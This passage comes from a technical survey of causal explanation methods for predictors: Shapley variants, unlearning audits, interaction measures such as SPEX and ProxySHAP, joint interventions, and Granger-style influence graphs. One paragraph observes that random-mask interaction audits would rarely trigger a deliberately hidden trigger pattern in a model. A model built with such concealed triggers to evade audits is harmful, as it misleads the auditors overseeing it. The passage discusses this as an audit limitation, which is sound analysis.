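A variant called asymmetric Shapley values counts causes before their effects, so x₁ would get the full 0.8 in the first row. Heskes and colleagues point out that these credits can change when the analyst adds a causal arrow of zero strength. For example, suppose a program outputs 1 when two independent fair binary inputs differ. When the output is 1, each input gets a credit of 1/4. If the analyst declares that the first input comes before the second, the credits become 0 and 1/2, even if the first has no effect on the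 second.

### Explaining the program or the outcome

In *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference*, Parafita, Garriga and colleagues (2025) study do-Shapley, a closely related method that earlier researchers had proposed but found hard to compute. Their example involves an employee's age, education, seniority and salary, and the goal is to find the effect of education alone on salary. Marginal averaging gives the employee a degree but ignores its effect on seniority. Conditional averaging adjusts seniority, but it also shifts age towards the ages of people with degrees, even though giving someone a degree doesn't change their age. Do-Shapley lets seniority respond to the degree and leaves age unchanged.

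In this graph, the effect of education on salary is identifiable from ordinary records:

E[salary | do(education = e)] = average over ages of E[salary | e, age]

With K variables, there are up to 2ᴷ groups to evaluate, and each may need a different formula. Parafita and colleagues instead train one structural causal model, with the assumed graph, to reproduce the joint distribution. They then simulate each intervention in that model. The trained equations don't have to match the real ones, as long as the effects are identifiable.

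The same procedure can explain either a predictor or the outcome it predicts. To explain a predictor, the analyst puts its output in the graph in place of the real salary. To explain salaries, the analyst keeps the real salary in the graph. The credits then describe effects in the world, as long as the graph is correct and every effect in the calculation is identifiable. The predictor plays no part in this second use, because the causal information comes from the graph and the data. Parafita and colleagues acknowledge that errors in the graph can distort the results.

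*Causal SHAP* (Ng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tries to remove the need for a user-supplied graph by learning one from the data with independence tests. These tests often can't determine the direction of an arrow, and they never can for the pair of normally distributed variables that fit two opposite systems. The method also multiplies each input's credit by its estimated effect on the real outcome, so the credit depends on the world as well as the program. Suppose a noisier version of the coastal records includes temperature, and a program receives both columns but uses only sales. Given the correct graph, the method would assign all the credit to temperature and none to sales, because sales don't cause drownings. An auditor would be misled about which column the program uses.

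### Testing whether a model has forgotten an input

Auditors sometimes need to know only how a model responds to a real change. Machine unlearning means altering a trained model so that certain data no longer influence it. A lender that bans the use of applicants' exact location, for instance, might retrain its model without the location column, after which changing only the recorded location has no effect. But if the model uses commuting distance, an applicant who moves house will still get a different risk score.

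*CAFÉ* (Mazhar and Galhotra, 2026) tests for this remaining influence using only the model's predictions and a graph of what the banned input affects. It constructs two versions of each person's inputs, one with a low value of the banned input and one with a high value. It recomputes the inputs downstream of the banned one in both versions, keeping the person's unexplained variation where possible, and takes the difference between the two predictions. The score is the average absolute difference across people. Holding some of the downstream inputs fixed shows which routes the influence takes.

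Mazhar and Galhotra tested CAFÉ on two standard artificial networks, one about car insurance and one about patient monitoring. For each network, they compared 60 models that still depended on the banned input after one of four unlearning methods with 15 controls trained without that input or anything downstream of it. On both networks, CAFÉ flagged all 60 models and none of the controls. Direct clamps and standard importance scores missed every model retrained without the banned column, although 84% of the input's influence remained in one network and 93% in the other.

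CAFÉ flagged none of the controls. This follows from the design, because a model that uses nothing downstream of the banned input gives the same prediction for both versions. It also depends on the graph being correct. When the researchers added a false arrow from the banned input to something the controls used, CAFÉ flagged 93% of the controls in one network and 80% in the other. An omitted arrow is more dangerous, because CAFÉ would pass a model influenced by the banned input if the graph left out every path of that influence.

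The researchers retrained an income model on US census data without the column for sex. CAFÉ estimated that 94% of the influence of sex remained, largely through a column that records whether someone is a husband or a wife. This estimate relies on an assumed causal order of the columns, and the data contain no true figure to compare it with.

CAFÉ ignores associations that come only from a common cause, unlike the audit by Adler and colleagues, which counts every proxy. In a test with X-ray images, the hospital and the scanner style shared a common cause, but neither affected the other. CAFÉ correctly reported no influence of the hospital, even though the researchers could partly predict the hospital from the model's internal representation of the images. All of these scores measure what the model would do if location or sex changed, not whether location affects default or sex affects income.

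### Data from several environments

Without a full causal graph or an experiment, researchers can sometimes learn about causal effects by comparing relationships between variables across hospitals, years or countries. In invariant prediction, they look for a set of inputs whose relation to the outcome is the same in every setting. They do this because a change elsewhere in the system can alter other associations but does not change the equation that determines the outcome.

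In the system where A affects Y and Y affects D, suppose D is a laboratory test and a second hospital's instrument has a noise variance of 4 instead of 1.

| Inputs | Best predictor in the first hospital | Best predictor in the second |
|---|---|---|
| A and D | 0.5A + 0.5D | 0.8A + 0.2D |
| A only | A | A |

The relation between A and Y is the same in both hospitals, so invariant prediction keeps A and drops D. Clamping A in the resulting predictor gives 1, the true effect. This assumes that Y's equation is the same in both hospitals and that the hospitals differ in a way that makes D fail the invariance test. If they differed only in the distribution of A among their patients, (A + D)/2 would be the best predictor in both, and D would pass.

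*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) mentions similar work in reinforcement learning, where programs learn by trial and error. Researchers there have used invariance to find descriptions of a situation that still work in new environments.

### Reading a causal model off an agent's choices

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, approach the question from the other end. They prove that an agent that copes with enough changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of it. An agent here is anything that makes a decision to achieve a high score, so the result covers a classifier that adapts its labels to new conditions. The theorem has four main conditions:

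- The agent does well after every local intervention and every random mixture of them. A local intervention sets or transforms a variable without reference to the others, and the set includes interventions on variables the agent cannot observe.
- The agent's decision does not affect the environment.
- No single policy is best for every possible distribution of the environment.
- The environment is not one of the rare, finely tuned ones in which a cause of the score never changes its expected value.

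The agent receives a description of each intervention. To recover the causal model, an observer must know the scoring rule and the list of variables. If the agent always chooses optimally, the observer can use its choices to recover the graph and the probabilities for everything that affects the score. If the agent falls slightly short of the best possible score, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to the shortfall, and the observer may miss weak arrows in the graph.

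A simplified version of their procedure uses an unreliable lamp. The lamp lights 80% of the time when someone puts the switch up and 30% of the time when someone puts it down. The agent bets on whether the lamp is lit, without seeing it, and scores 1 for a correct bet. An observer who doesn't know the two percentages can find them as follows:

1. Announce that the switch will be up in a random share q of rounds and that someone will force the lamp off in the rest. The lamp is then lit in 0.8q of rounds.
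2. Raise q and watch the bets. The agent switches from "off" to "lit" when 0.8q passes 1/2, which happens at q = 0.625.
3. Work backwards from the switching point: 1/(2 × 0.625) = 0.8.
4. Repeat with the switch down, but force the lamp on in the remaining rounds. The lamp is lit in 1 − 0.7q of rounds, so the bet changes at q = 0.714, which gives 1 − 1/(2 × 0.714) = 0.3.

The two probabilities differ, so the switch affects the lamp. Richens and Everitt tested the full algorithm on 1,000 randomly generated environments with two hidden binary variables and showed that it could recover causal models from agents' choices.

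This procedure is a series of input clamps, but the clamped input is a description of an intervention. The observer can recover the real probabilities from the agent's bets only because the theorem assumes that the bets are nearly optimal after every intervention. An agent with false beliefs about the lamp would also switch bets at some value of q, and the observer would recover those false beliefs. To check that the bets are nearly optimal, someone would need to carry out the interventions or already know their effects. The theorem therefore shows what robust agents must know, but it doesn't provide a way to get causal knowledge from a predictor that nobody has tested under interventions.

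### Agents that pursue many goals

The requirement that decisions don't affect the environment excludes robots and most other agents that act over time. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* credits Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) with extending the theorem to sequences of decisions that do affect the environment. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that pursue many goals in one unchanging environment with a finite number of states, where the agent can get from any state to any other.

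A goal in their framework is a sequence of up to n steps, or a choice between such sequences. The agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. From the choices of such an agent, an observer can estimate the probability P that an action in one state leads to another, with an error of at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the bound is about 0.075 when n is 101 and 0.024 when n is 1,001.

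The observer gets these estimates by offering the agent a choice of goals. For example, the agent can aim for an action to succeed at most k times in 100 attempts, or more than k times, and its first move shows which goal it chose. If the action succeeds 70% of the time, an optimal agent changes its choice when k reaches 70. Richens and colleagues also prove that this can't work for agents that pursue only immediate results, since such an agent can be optimal without its choices revealing anything about the probabilities.

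An experiment tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The trained agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the average error of the estimates was still low and fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

The recovered model describes the effects of the agent's own actions, but generally not how variables within the same time step affect each other. If the switch and the lamp always change together within a step, an agent can plan well without knowing which affects the other. If someone started forcing the lamp on, the agent would need to know. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments takes strictly more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

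Work published in 2026 relaxes some of the assumptions. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the result to agents that choose partly at random, provided that δ is below 1/2, and to agents that cannot observe the whole environment. The estimates from randomising agents are less accurate. Cifuentes also shows that competence at simpler goals, each a choice between only two sequences, is enough. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* drops the assumption that the agent is told its task or environment, and examines what the agent's memory must then contain.

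### Why test accuracy is not enough

A standard test set comes from the same distribution as the training data, so it measures performance in one environment where nobody has intervened. The two systems with normally distributed A and Y show how little this reveals about causes. In both, the best predictor of Y is 0.5A, with a mean squared error of 0.75 on ordinary test data. If someone then sets A at random, with the same variance as before, the results differ:

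| System | Error on ordinary test data | Error after randomising A | Best possible error after randomising A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A causes Y | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Y causes A | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1 |

In the second system, the best response to the intervention is to ignore A. A predictor trained on ordinary data cannot learn this, and a larger test set from the same source would not expose the problem. Richens and Everitt conclude that adapting to such shifts "contains a hidden causal discovery problem", which the training data must provide enough information to solve.

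A model that correctly predicts the result of every intervention can still leave some causal questions unanswered. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) notes that two models can give the same predictions for interventions but different answers about what would have happened in a particular case. Suppose that X is 0 or 1 and N is a fair coin flip recorded as 0 or 1. In one system Y equals N, and in another Y is 1 exactly when X and N differ. In both systems, Y has a 50% chance of being 1 whichever value X is set to. But if N is held fixed, changing X never changes Y in the first system and always changes it in the second.

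## Clamping one input and clamping several together

An input can be essential to a program even if clamping it alone changes nothing. For example, the function x₁ AND x₂ outputs 1 only when both binary inputs are 1. If both start at 0, clamping either one to 1 leaves the output at 0, but clamping both to 1 raises it to 1. The function x₁ OR x₂ outputs 1 when at least one input is 1. If both start at 1, clamping either one to 0 changes nothing because the other is still 1, but clamping both to 0 lowers the output to 0. Redundant neurons inside a network produce the same pattern as OR. XOR outputs 1 when the inputs differ. If both start at 0, clamping either one to 1 raises the output to 1, but clamping both to 1 leaves it at 0.

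The change from clamping one input is its single-input effect, and the change from clamping several at once is their joint effect. The interaction between two inputs is the difference between their joint effect and the sum of their single-input effects:

interaction = joint effect − effect of x₁ alone − effect of x₂ alone

| Function and starting case | x₁ alone | x₂ alone | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
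| AND at (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| OR at (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| XOR at (0, 0) | +1 | +1 | 0 | −2 |

Averaging over cases helps with AND and OR but makes XOR harder to detect. Suppose the inputs are independent and each equals 1 with probability 1/2. As an input goes from 0 to 1, its partial dependence curve rises from 0 to 1/2 for AND and from 1/2 to 1 for OR. For XOR the curve is flat at 1/2 because opposite effects cancel, as in the counterexample to the first theorem of Cheng and colleagues.

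Clamping inputs one at a time also misses a lot in trained classifiers. Datta, Sen and Zick, in *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, examined a classifier that predicts whether people earn more than $50,000 a year. They replaced each person's inputs one at a time with values drawn from the rest of the data. For more than half of the 19,537 people, no single replacement changed the prediction.

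### Measuring the influence of a set

Datta and colleagues responded by replacing several inputs together. Their measure, quantitative input influence, works as follows:

1. Choose a quantity of interest, such as one person's decision, the share of women a program approves, or the gap in approvals between two groups.
2. Choose a set of inputs, and replace their values with those of a person drawn at random from the data. Leave the other inputs alone.
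3. Compare the quantity before and after, averaging over many draws.

When the set contains only one input, this is an ordinary clamp to random values. In the paper's example, a moving company's program approves 20% of women. Randomising the gender field leaves that figure unchanged, while randomising the field for lifting ability raises it. The program therefore uses lifting ability, even though gender and approval are correlated in the data.

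Replacing several inputs together can reveal joint effects that replacing one at a time misses. Suppose a program shows an advert for a high-paying job only to people who are old and have a high income. For someone young with a low income, replacing either input alone never changes the decision, so each has an influence of zero. If a quarter of people in the data are both old and well paid, replacing both inputs together changes the decision with probability 1/4, so their joint influence is 1/4.

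A set's influence doesn't show how its members combine. For XOR at (0, 0), with the same fair inputs as before, randomising one input changes the output half the time, and so does randomising both. An auditor who looked only at the pair's influence would not learn that the two changes can cancel. A set can also have high influence because of a single member. Because the replacement values come from real people, a combination that nobody in the data has is never tested, even if the program responds to it.

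To find how much each input contributes to the influence of a set, Datta and colleagues subtract the set's influence without that input from its influence with it. They then average these differences over sets using the Shapley formula.

### Measuring the interaction itself

Functional analysis of variance (ANOVA) splits a predictor into a constant, a term for each input alone, a term for each pair, and so on. Each term after the constant averages zero and is uncorrelated with the terms for its subsets. *Inherently Interpretable Tree Ensemble Learning* (2024) explains that without such constraints the split is not unique. For example, AND equals x₁ × x₂, which looks like pure interaction, but it also equals half of (x₁ + x₂ − XOR), which includes a term for each input alone.

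With independent fair inputs, the variance of each output divides up like this:

| Share of the variance | AND | OR | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ alone | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| x₂ alone | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Interaction | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |

These shares don't distinguish AND from OR, whose interactions are equal in size but opposite in sign. *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (2019) describes the two interactions as identical, since both functions are XOR with single-input terms added, but this is true only of their size. An auditor needs the sign to tell whether a program requires both inputs or accepts either.

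The shares also depend on the data. *Dropout as a Regularizer of Interaction Effects* (2020) points out that a product of two inputs is a pure interaction only if the inputs are uncorrelated and have a mean of zero. In the same AND program, the interaction accounts for only 5% of the variance if each input is 1 in 90% of cases, but 82% if each is 1 in 10% of cases.

Friedman and Popescu's H-statistic, from *Predictive learning via rule ensembles* (2008), uses partial dependence to measure a similar share. PD₁₂ is the average output with both inputs clamped, and PD₁ and PD₂ are the averages with one clamped. After shifting each curve to have a mean of zero:

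H² = sum of (PD₁₂ − PD₁ − PD₂)² / sum of PD₁₂²

The sums run over the cases in the data. H² is 0 if the two inputs do not interact. For the fair inputs above, it is 1/3 for AND and OR and 1 for XOR. Because H² is a proportion, it can be large for an interaction that has little effect on the output. If a program computes 100x₃ + 0.01 × XOR(x₁, x₂), the pair x₁ and x₂ has an H² of 1, although x₃ produces nearly all the variation in the output. The paper suggests dividing by the variance of the whole predictor when the size of the interaction matters.

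Averaging over the remaining inputs can also hide an interaction. If three independent inputs are each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the output is their product, every curve for one or two inputs is flat, so only a test of all three together can detect the interaction. The paper gives such a test, which subtracts the contributions of pairs and single inputs from the three-input curve.

In a simulation with 5,000 cases and 100 inputs, only eight of which affected the outcome, these statistics correctly identified a three-way interaction among x₁, x₂ and x₃ and a two-way interaction between x₄ and x₅. To judge which values were larger than expected by chance, the researchers generated artificial datasets without interactions, retrained the model on each, and recomputed the statistics.

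If x₁ and x₂ are nearly equal, a predictor can replace x₁² with x₁ × x₂ and lose almost no accuracy. The H-statistic will then indicate an interaction that the real process lacks. *Predictive learning via rule ensembles* reduces the problem by favoring splits on inputs that a decision tree has already used.

The Shapley interaction index adapts the rule for dividing credit to pairs of inputs. As *TN-SHAP-G* (2026) sets out, for n inputs it is

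Σ over S of [|S|! (n − |S| − 2)! / (n − 1)!] × [v(S with both) − v(S with i) − v(S with j) + v(S)]

S runs over the groups of inputs that contain neither i nor j, and v is the payoff of a group. The second bracket is the interaction between i and j when the inputs in S already have their new values. With only two inputs, S can only be the empty group, so no averaging is needed. If v is the output with the chosen inputs clamped, the index then gives the +1, −1 and −2 in the first table.

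By convention, a positive index means the inputs complement each other, and a negative index means they are redundant. That description fits AND and OR but not XOR, where the second clamp undoes the first. With more inputs, the average can hide the interaction altogether. Suppose a program outputs x₁ × x₂ if x₃ is 1 and −x₁ × x₂ if x₃ is 0. If all the inputs start at 0 and are clamped to 1, the interaction between x₁ and x₂ is −1 before x₃ changes and +1 afterwards, so their index is 0.

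### When single clamps are enough

Single clamps are enough if the predictor is additive, meaning that it is a sum of separate functions of each input:

f(x) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

If a predictor's output is a sum of functions that each use only one input, the joint effect of clamping any set of inputs is the sum of their single-input effects, whatever the starting case. This holds however irregular the functions are. An analyst who has drawn one curve per input for one case can therefore work out the output for every other case.

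Additivity depends on which output the analyst measures. Suppose a program gives an applicant one point for x₁ and one for x₂. The score is additive. But if the program approves anyone with at least two points, the decision is x₁ AND x₂. If one point is enough, the decision is x₁ OR x₂. No single cut-off on an additive score produces XOR. Many of the people for whom Datta and colleagues found no single influence may have been too far from a cut-off for changing one input to alter the decision. An auditor who can see the score should record it when clamping inputs.

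Logistic regression is additive in the log-odds, the logarithm of the odds of the outcome, but not in the probability. If two inputs each add 2 to log-odds that start at −4, the probability rises from 1.8% to 11.9% with either input alone and to 50% with both. The interaction is 0 in log-odds and about 28 percentage points in probability.

An analyst with only black-box access can't assume additivity, and checking every pair of inputs can miss interactions among three or more, as the product of three signs shows.

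### The number of combinations

With 50 inputs and one alternative value for each, clamping every input singly takes 50 runs per case, plus one for the starting output. Clamping every pair takes 1,225 runs, which is still manageable. But there are 2⁵⁰ subsets, or about 1.1 quadrillion, and trying them all would take about 36 years at a million runs a second. Measuring any one subset is feasible, however. By the sampling bound that Datta and colleagues use, about 18,400 random draws are enough to estimate its influence to within 0.01 with 95% confidence, regardless of the size of the dataset.

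Recent methods avoid trying every subset by assuming that few of them matter. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) raised the practical limit for finding interactions from about 20 inputs to about 1,000. In one example, a classifier rates the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress" as positive. Methods that score words one at a time credit both "never" and "fails" for the positive rating, while SPEX identifies the double negative as a pair.

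SPEX hides different combinations of words and records the output for each. It chooses the combinations using an error-correcting code, a technique for recovering messages from noisy transmissions. Each important set of words leaves a distinctive pattern in the outputs, which the algorithm decodes to identify the words in the set. On long inputs, the resulting approximation reproduced the models' outputs up to 20% better than one-at-a-time methods.

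With 100 inputs, SPEX needs about 20,000 runs of the model to find interactions among up to five of them. That is far fewer than the 75 million groups of exactly five, but it is still a lot of computation for a large language model. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) matched SPEX's accuracy with about a tenth as many runs. The method hides random combinations of inputs, trains boosted decision trees to predict the model's output from which inputs were hidden, and extracts the interactions from the trees.

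The saving also relies on the assumption that a large interaction usually comes with large effects for subsets of the same inputs. The researchers tested this on a sentiment task and an image-captioning task. When they removed one input at a time from the strongest interactions, over 80% of the resulting smaller sets were also among the strongest. AND and OR fit the assumption, but pure XOR doesn't because neither input has an average effect on its own, so a tree that chooses one split at a time gains nothing from the first split. The 80% figure also comes from SPEX's own approximations of the models, so it would not count interactions that SPEX had missed.

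The newest of these methods, ProxySHAP, also trains trees on sampled combinations. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) gives a fast way to compute exact interaction indices for the trees and an optional correction for their errors. Across 54 datasets, ProxySHAP had lower error than ProxySPEX and an older regression method, often by orders of magnitude. It handled more than 1,000 inputs and took 2,048 runs to explain one output of SigLIP-2, which matches images with text.

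The comparison is convincing where the true indices are known. The researchers could run every combination of up to 25 inputs (about 34 million combinations for 25). In many of the tabular tests, the model was a set of boosted trees, which could favour a tree-based method, but ProxySHAP also led on transformers and other networks. The correction was less reliable. Thies and colleagues recommend it mainly for fewer than 30 inputs, because for interactions among up to k of n inputs, the number of samples must be much larger than nᵏ⁻¹. For interactions among up to three of 50 inputs, that means far more than 2,500 samples.

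Without the correction, ProxySHAP assigns an interaction of exactly zero to any inputs that never appear together on one path through a tree. This makes it fast, but a zero may only mean that the sample missed the interaction. Suppose someone builds a program that misbehaves only when ten particular words are present and ten others are absent. A random mask of the kind ProxySPEX uses matches that pattern about once in a million tries. With 256 words, the largest budget in the paper's tests allows 16,384 masks, so the chance of triggering the behaviour is under 2%. These methods are good at finding the interactions that shape a model's ordinary outputs, but an auditor should not rely on them to find hidden triggers.

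### Combining interventions in the world

Researchers can find the joint effect of clamping two inputs by running the predictor with both clamped. The same experiment in the world may be too expensive or dangerous, and the number of combinations grows as fast as it does for the predictor. Researchers would therefore like to predict joint effects from experiments that change one thing at a time, but in general those experiments don't provide enough information to do so.

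Suppose either of two drugs, taken alone, cures patients who would otherwise stay ill. These results fit both OR, in which patients who take both drugs also recover, and XOR, in which the drugs cancel out. Records of patients who took both might help distinguish the two, but a hidden factor could affect both who takes the drugs and who recovers.

Saengkyongam and Silva (2020), in *Learning Joint Nonlinear Effects from Single-variable Interventions*, show that even ordinary records and a full set of single experiments can leave the joint effect open. A hidden variable U is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. In both of their systems, X₁ = U and X₂ = X₁ AND U. The systems differ only in the outcome:

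System 1: Y = X₁ AND X₂ AND U

System 2: Y = X₂ AND U

| Intervention | Y in system 1 | Y in system 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | U | U |
| X₁ set to 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X₁ set to 1 | U | U |
| X₂ set to 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X₂ set to 1 | U | U |
| X₁ set to 0 and X₂ set to 1 | 0 | U |

The values of X₁ and X₂ also match in every row, so only the joint experiment can distinguish the systems. The distinguishing case is X₁ = 0, X₂ = 1 and U = 1. Setting X₂ to 1 alone gives X₁ = 0 only when U is 0, and then Y is 0 in both systems.

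A predictor trained on ordinary records can't supply the missing information, because X₁ and X₂ are always equal in those records, so clamping X₁ to 0 and X₂ to 1 gives it an input outside the support of its training data.

*Estimating Joint Interventional Distributions from Marginal Interventional Data* (2024) attributes the general difficulty for binary variables to the number of unknowns growing exponentially with the number of variables, while the number of equations grows only linearly. Ten binary treatments have 1,024 joint settings, but only 20 settings of a single treatment.

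### Assumptions that restore identification

Saengkyongam and Silva prove that the joint effect of several treatments is identifiable from observational data and experiments that each intervene on one treatment, if every variable equals a function of its causes plus normally distributed noise. The variables must be continuous, and the causal graph must be known and have no cycles. The result holds even if hidden common causes make the noise terms correlated, and the treatments can interact in any way.

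The proof works because a hidden common cause then shifts the average outcome by an amount that depends only on the correlations between noise terms. The analyst can find those correlations by comparing the single experiments with each other and with the ordinary records, then subtract the shift from the recorded outcomes to get the joint effect.

They tested this on a simulated gene network with nine treatments. The errors of an ordinary regression on the pooled data grew sharply as hidden confounding increased, while those of their method did not. But they generated the data from a model with additive normal noise, so the test doesn't show what happens when real genes violate that assumption. Their predictions were much less certain for combinations of treatments that rarely occurred in the ordinary records.

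In *Learning Joint Interventional Effects from Single-Variable Interventions in Additive Models*, Kekić, Garrido Mejia and Schölkopf (2025) replace the requirement of normal noise with the assumption that the treatments contribute to the outcome separately. Each treatment may have its own hidden cause, which can change the size of that treatment's effect, but no hidden cause may affect two treatments. The treatments may affect one another, and the analyst doesn't need to know how. The same combinations of treatments must be possible in the records and in every experiment.

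For two treatments, their decomposition implies

E[Y | do(a₁, a₂)] = E[Y | do(a₁), a₂] + E[Y | a₁, do(a₂)] − E[Y | a₁, a₂]

Suppose people who happen to have treatment levels a₁ and a₂ have an average outcome of 10, including 1 unit from the hidden cause of the first treatment and 2 from the hidden cause of the second. Setting the first treatment experimentally removes the 1 unit from its hidden cause, so people with the same two levels average 9. Setting only the second removes 2 units, so they average 8. The joint effect of setting both treatments is 9 + 8 − 10 = 7, which excludes both hidden contributions.

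The method assumes that the treatments do not interact in their effect on the outcome, so a doctor can't use it to find out whether two drugs strengthen or cancel each other. Kekić and colleagues think additivity is reasonable for many drug combinations and for advertising channels, but they cite ecological research in which additive models underestimated the risk of extinction because threats reinforced each other.

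Researchers can relax the assumption by running some joint experiments. If 50 yes-or-no treatments fall into ten groups of five, and only treatments within a group interact or share hidden causes, then joint experiments within each group are enough, and these require 320 settings instead of 2⁵⁰.

In tests on 100 random systems with five treatments, the method was nearly as accurate as a model trained on joint experiments and clearly better than one trained on ordinary records alone. However, it needed more than ten times as much data to reach similar accuracy, so it suits cases where joint experiments are impossible or very expensive rather than merely inconvenient.

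### Who gets the credit for a joint effect

Suppose two inputs start at 0 and we change both to 1, one after the other. With AND, only the second change raises the output, so the credit each input gets depends on the order. With OR, the first change raises it instead. The Shapley value averages over the two orders, so each input gets 1/2 for both AND and OR. With XOR, the first change adds 1 and the second subtracts 1, so each input gets 0.

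One objection to this equal split is that real features often have a causal order. Suppose an office admits people who have finished a safety course and hold a badge, and that finishing the course automatically produces a badge. The program that controls the door computes course AND badge. Putting someone through the course gets them in (an effect of 1), handing them a badge without the course does not (an effect of 0), and doing both has an effect of 1, so the real interaction is 0. But clamping the program's two inputs gives an effect of 0 for each input alone, an effect of 1 for both together, and an interaction of 1. If getting a badge instead caused people to finish the course, the badge would deserve all the credit, although the program would be the same.

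The objection is decisive if the credits are meant to guide someone who can change the real features. It has little force in an audit of the program, where there is no reason to put either field first. Reporting the single and joint effects separately avoids having to divide the credit.

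## Influence graphs from time-series predictors

A time-series forecaster takes in the histories of several quantities, such as prices or brain signals, and outputs the next value of each. If an analyst fixes the value of one series at one moment, the forecasts that change show which series the forecaster predicts from that value, and at what delay. Repeating this for every series gives a graph whose arrows are labeled with delays. It looks like a causal graph, and reading it causally is more tempting than with tabular data because an effect can't come before its cause.

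### Granger causality

In 1969 the economist Clive Granger proposed a test based on this ordering. A series X Granger-causes Y if the past of X improves the forecast of Y beyond what the other observed histories give, including Y's own. Butler, Machlanski and colleagues (2026), in *One Thing Leads to Another*, a tutorial on finding causes in time series, write the condition in terms of variance:

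Var(next Y | past of X, Y and Z) < Var(next Y | past of Y and Z)

Z is any other recorded series, and the inequality must also hold without Z. Granger's original test fits two linear models. The first predicts Y from its own last Q values, and the second also uses the last Q values of X. The test then checks whether the second model fits significantly better.

When a neural network replaces the linear models, the test consists of changing the network's inputs. Muhammad, Shivkant and Subramani (2026) explain in *Mask2Cause* that X is non-causal for Y in this approach if changing the history of X, with the other histories fixed, never changes the forecast of Y. *Learning Granger Causality under Latent Confounding via Intervention-Induced Heterogeneity* (2025) uses the same definition.

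So far this is a claim about prediction. Muhammad and colleagues list the assumptions under which they read it causally:

- No unrecorded series affects two of the recorded ones. This is causal sufficiency.
- Causes take at least one time step to act.
- Effects don't cancel exactly.
- The system works the same way throughout, and only a limited stretch of the past matters.
- Every combination of values can occur.

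*Causal Lag Structure Discovery in Confounded Time Series via Orthogonalized Adaptive Estimation* (2026) describes causal sufficiency as critical for moving from a statement about prediction to one about mechanisms. A hidden series that only carries an effect from X to Y is not a problem, because X still affects Y through it.

The last assumption on the list sounds like a technicality, but Butler and colleagues give a system that breaks it:

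Xₜ = 3.9 Xₜ₋₁ (1 − Xₜ₋₁)

Yₜ = 3.7 Yₜ₋₁ (1 − Yₜ₋₁ − 0.2 Xₜ₋₁)

In the tutorial's example, X affects Y but Y does not affect X, and there is no noise, so X can be calculated from two successive values of Y. The tutorial concludes that a test would falsely report that Y Granger-causes X. By the tutorial's own variance condition, however, the test would instead miss the link from X to Y. X's past already predicts X perfectly, so adding Y can't improve the forecast. Y's past also predicts Y perfectly, because it reveals X, so adding X can't improve that forecast. A forecaster that computes Y from both histories could therefore be exactly as accurate as one that uses only Y's history, but only the first would respond to a clamp on X.

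### From clamps to a graph

Redden, Wang and Li (2026), in *Causal-INSIGHT*, build a whole graph from clamps on a trained forecaster. They describe the result as the influence structure the model implies, and they claim to recover the real causal graph only under Granger-style assumptions. The method works as follows:

1. Train a forecaster to predict each series from its own past and from the past and present of the others. Freeze it.
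2. Run it on the recorded data and save the forecasts.
3. Clamp series i to a value x* at time 0, leaving every other input as recorded, and run the forecaster again. For most data x* is the largest value in the series. For simulated brain scans it is 0.
4. Record the absolute change in every forecast:

   S(i, j, t) = |forecast of j at t with i clamped − original forecast of j at t|

5. Take the largest change over time as the strength of the link from i to j, and the time at which it occurs as the delay.
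6. Rank the links by strength. For each pair of series, keep only the stronger direction. A series may also have a link to itself.
7. Choose how many of the top links to keep by minimising a score called Qbic.

The score is

Qbic = sum over series j of [n log(MSEⱼ) + λ kⱼ log(n)]

Here n is the number of forecast times, kⱼ is the number of links into j, and MSEⱼ is the frozen forecaster's mean squared error on j when the analyst masks every input series without a link to j. The first term rewards accuracy and the second penalises links. Redden and colleagues modelled the formula on the Bayesian information criterion, a standard score for choosing between statistical models, and set λ to 0.4 throughout.

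Suppose a forecaster for three series has learned these rules:

forecast of Xₜ = 0.5 Xₜ₋₁ + 0.02 Zₜ₋₁

forecast of Yₜ = 0.8 Xₜ₋₂ + 0.1 Zₜ₋₁

forecast of Zₜ = 0.6 Yₜ₋₁

Every series starts at 0.5 and has a maximum of 1, so each clamp raises one input by 0.5. Clamping X changes the forecast of X by 0.25 after one step and the forecast of Y by 0.40 after two. Clamping Y changes the forecast of Z by 0.30 after one step. Clamping Z changes the forecast of Y by 0.05 and the forecast of X by 0.01. The method drops the link from Z to Y because the link from Y to Z is stronger. With n = 100, each extra link adds a penalty of 0.4 × log(100), or 1.84, which it must offset by improving accuracy. The errors below are invented.

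| Link added | Peak change | Delay | Error before → after | Change in Qbic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X → Y | 0.40 | 2 | 0.040 → 0.020 | −67.5 |
| Y → Z | 0.30 | 1 | 0.030 → 0.021 | −33.8 |
| X → X | 0.25 | 1 | 0.025 → 0.020 | −20.5 |
| Z → X | 0.01 | 1 | 0.0200 → 0.0199 | +1.3 |

The method keeps the first three links and stops.

The graph has no arrow from X to Z, although this forecaster implies that a rise in X will reach Z through Y after three steps. The clamp doesn't show this effect because it leaves the later values of Y as recorded. The arrows therefore represent only direct links between inputs and forecasts, like the controlled direct effects that clamps measure in tabular data. To follow a change through the system, the analyst would have to feed each changed forecast back in as the next input.

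### Scores on simulated data

Redden and colleagues tested the method on simulated data with known causal graphs. Forty small datasets had three or four series arranged as a fork, a V, a mediator or a diamond. Ten came from a ten-variable version of Lorenz-96, a chaotic model of the atmosphere. Another 28 imitated functional MRI (fMRI) brain scans, with 5 to 50 series each.

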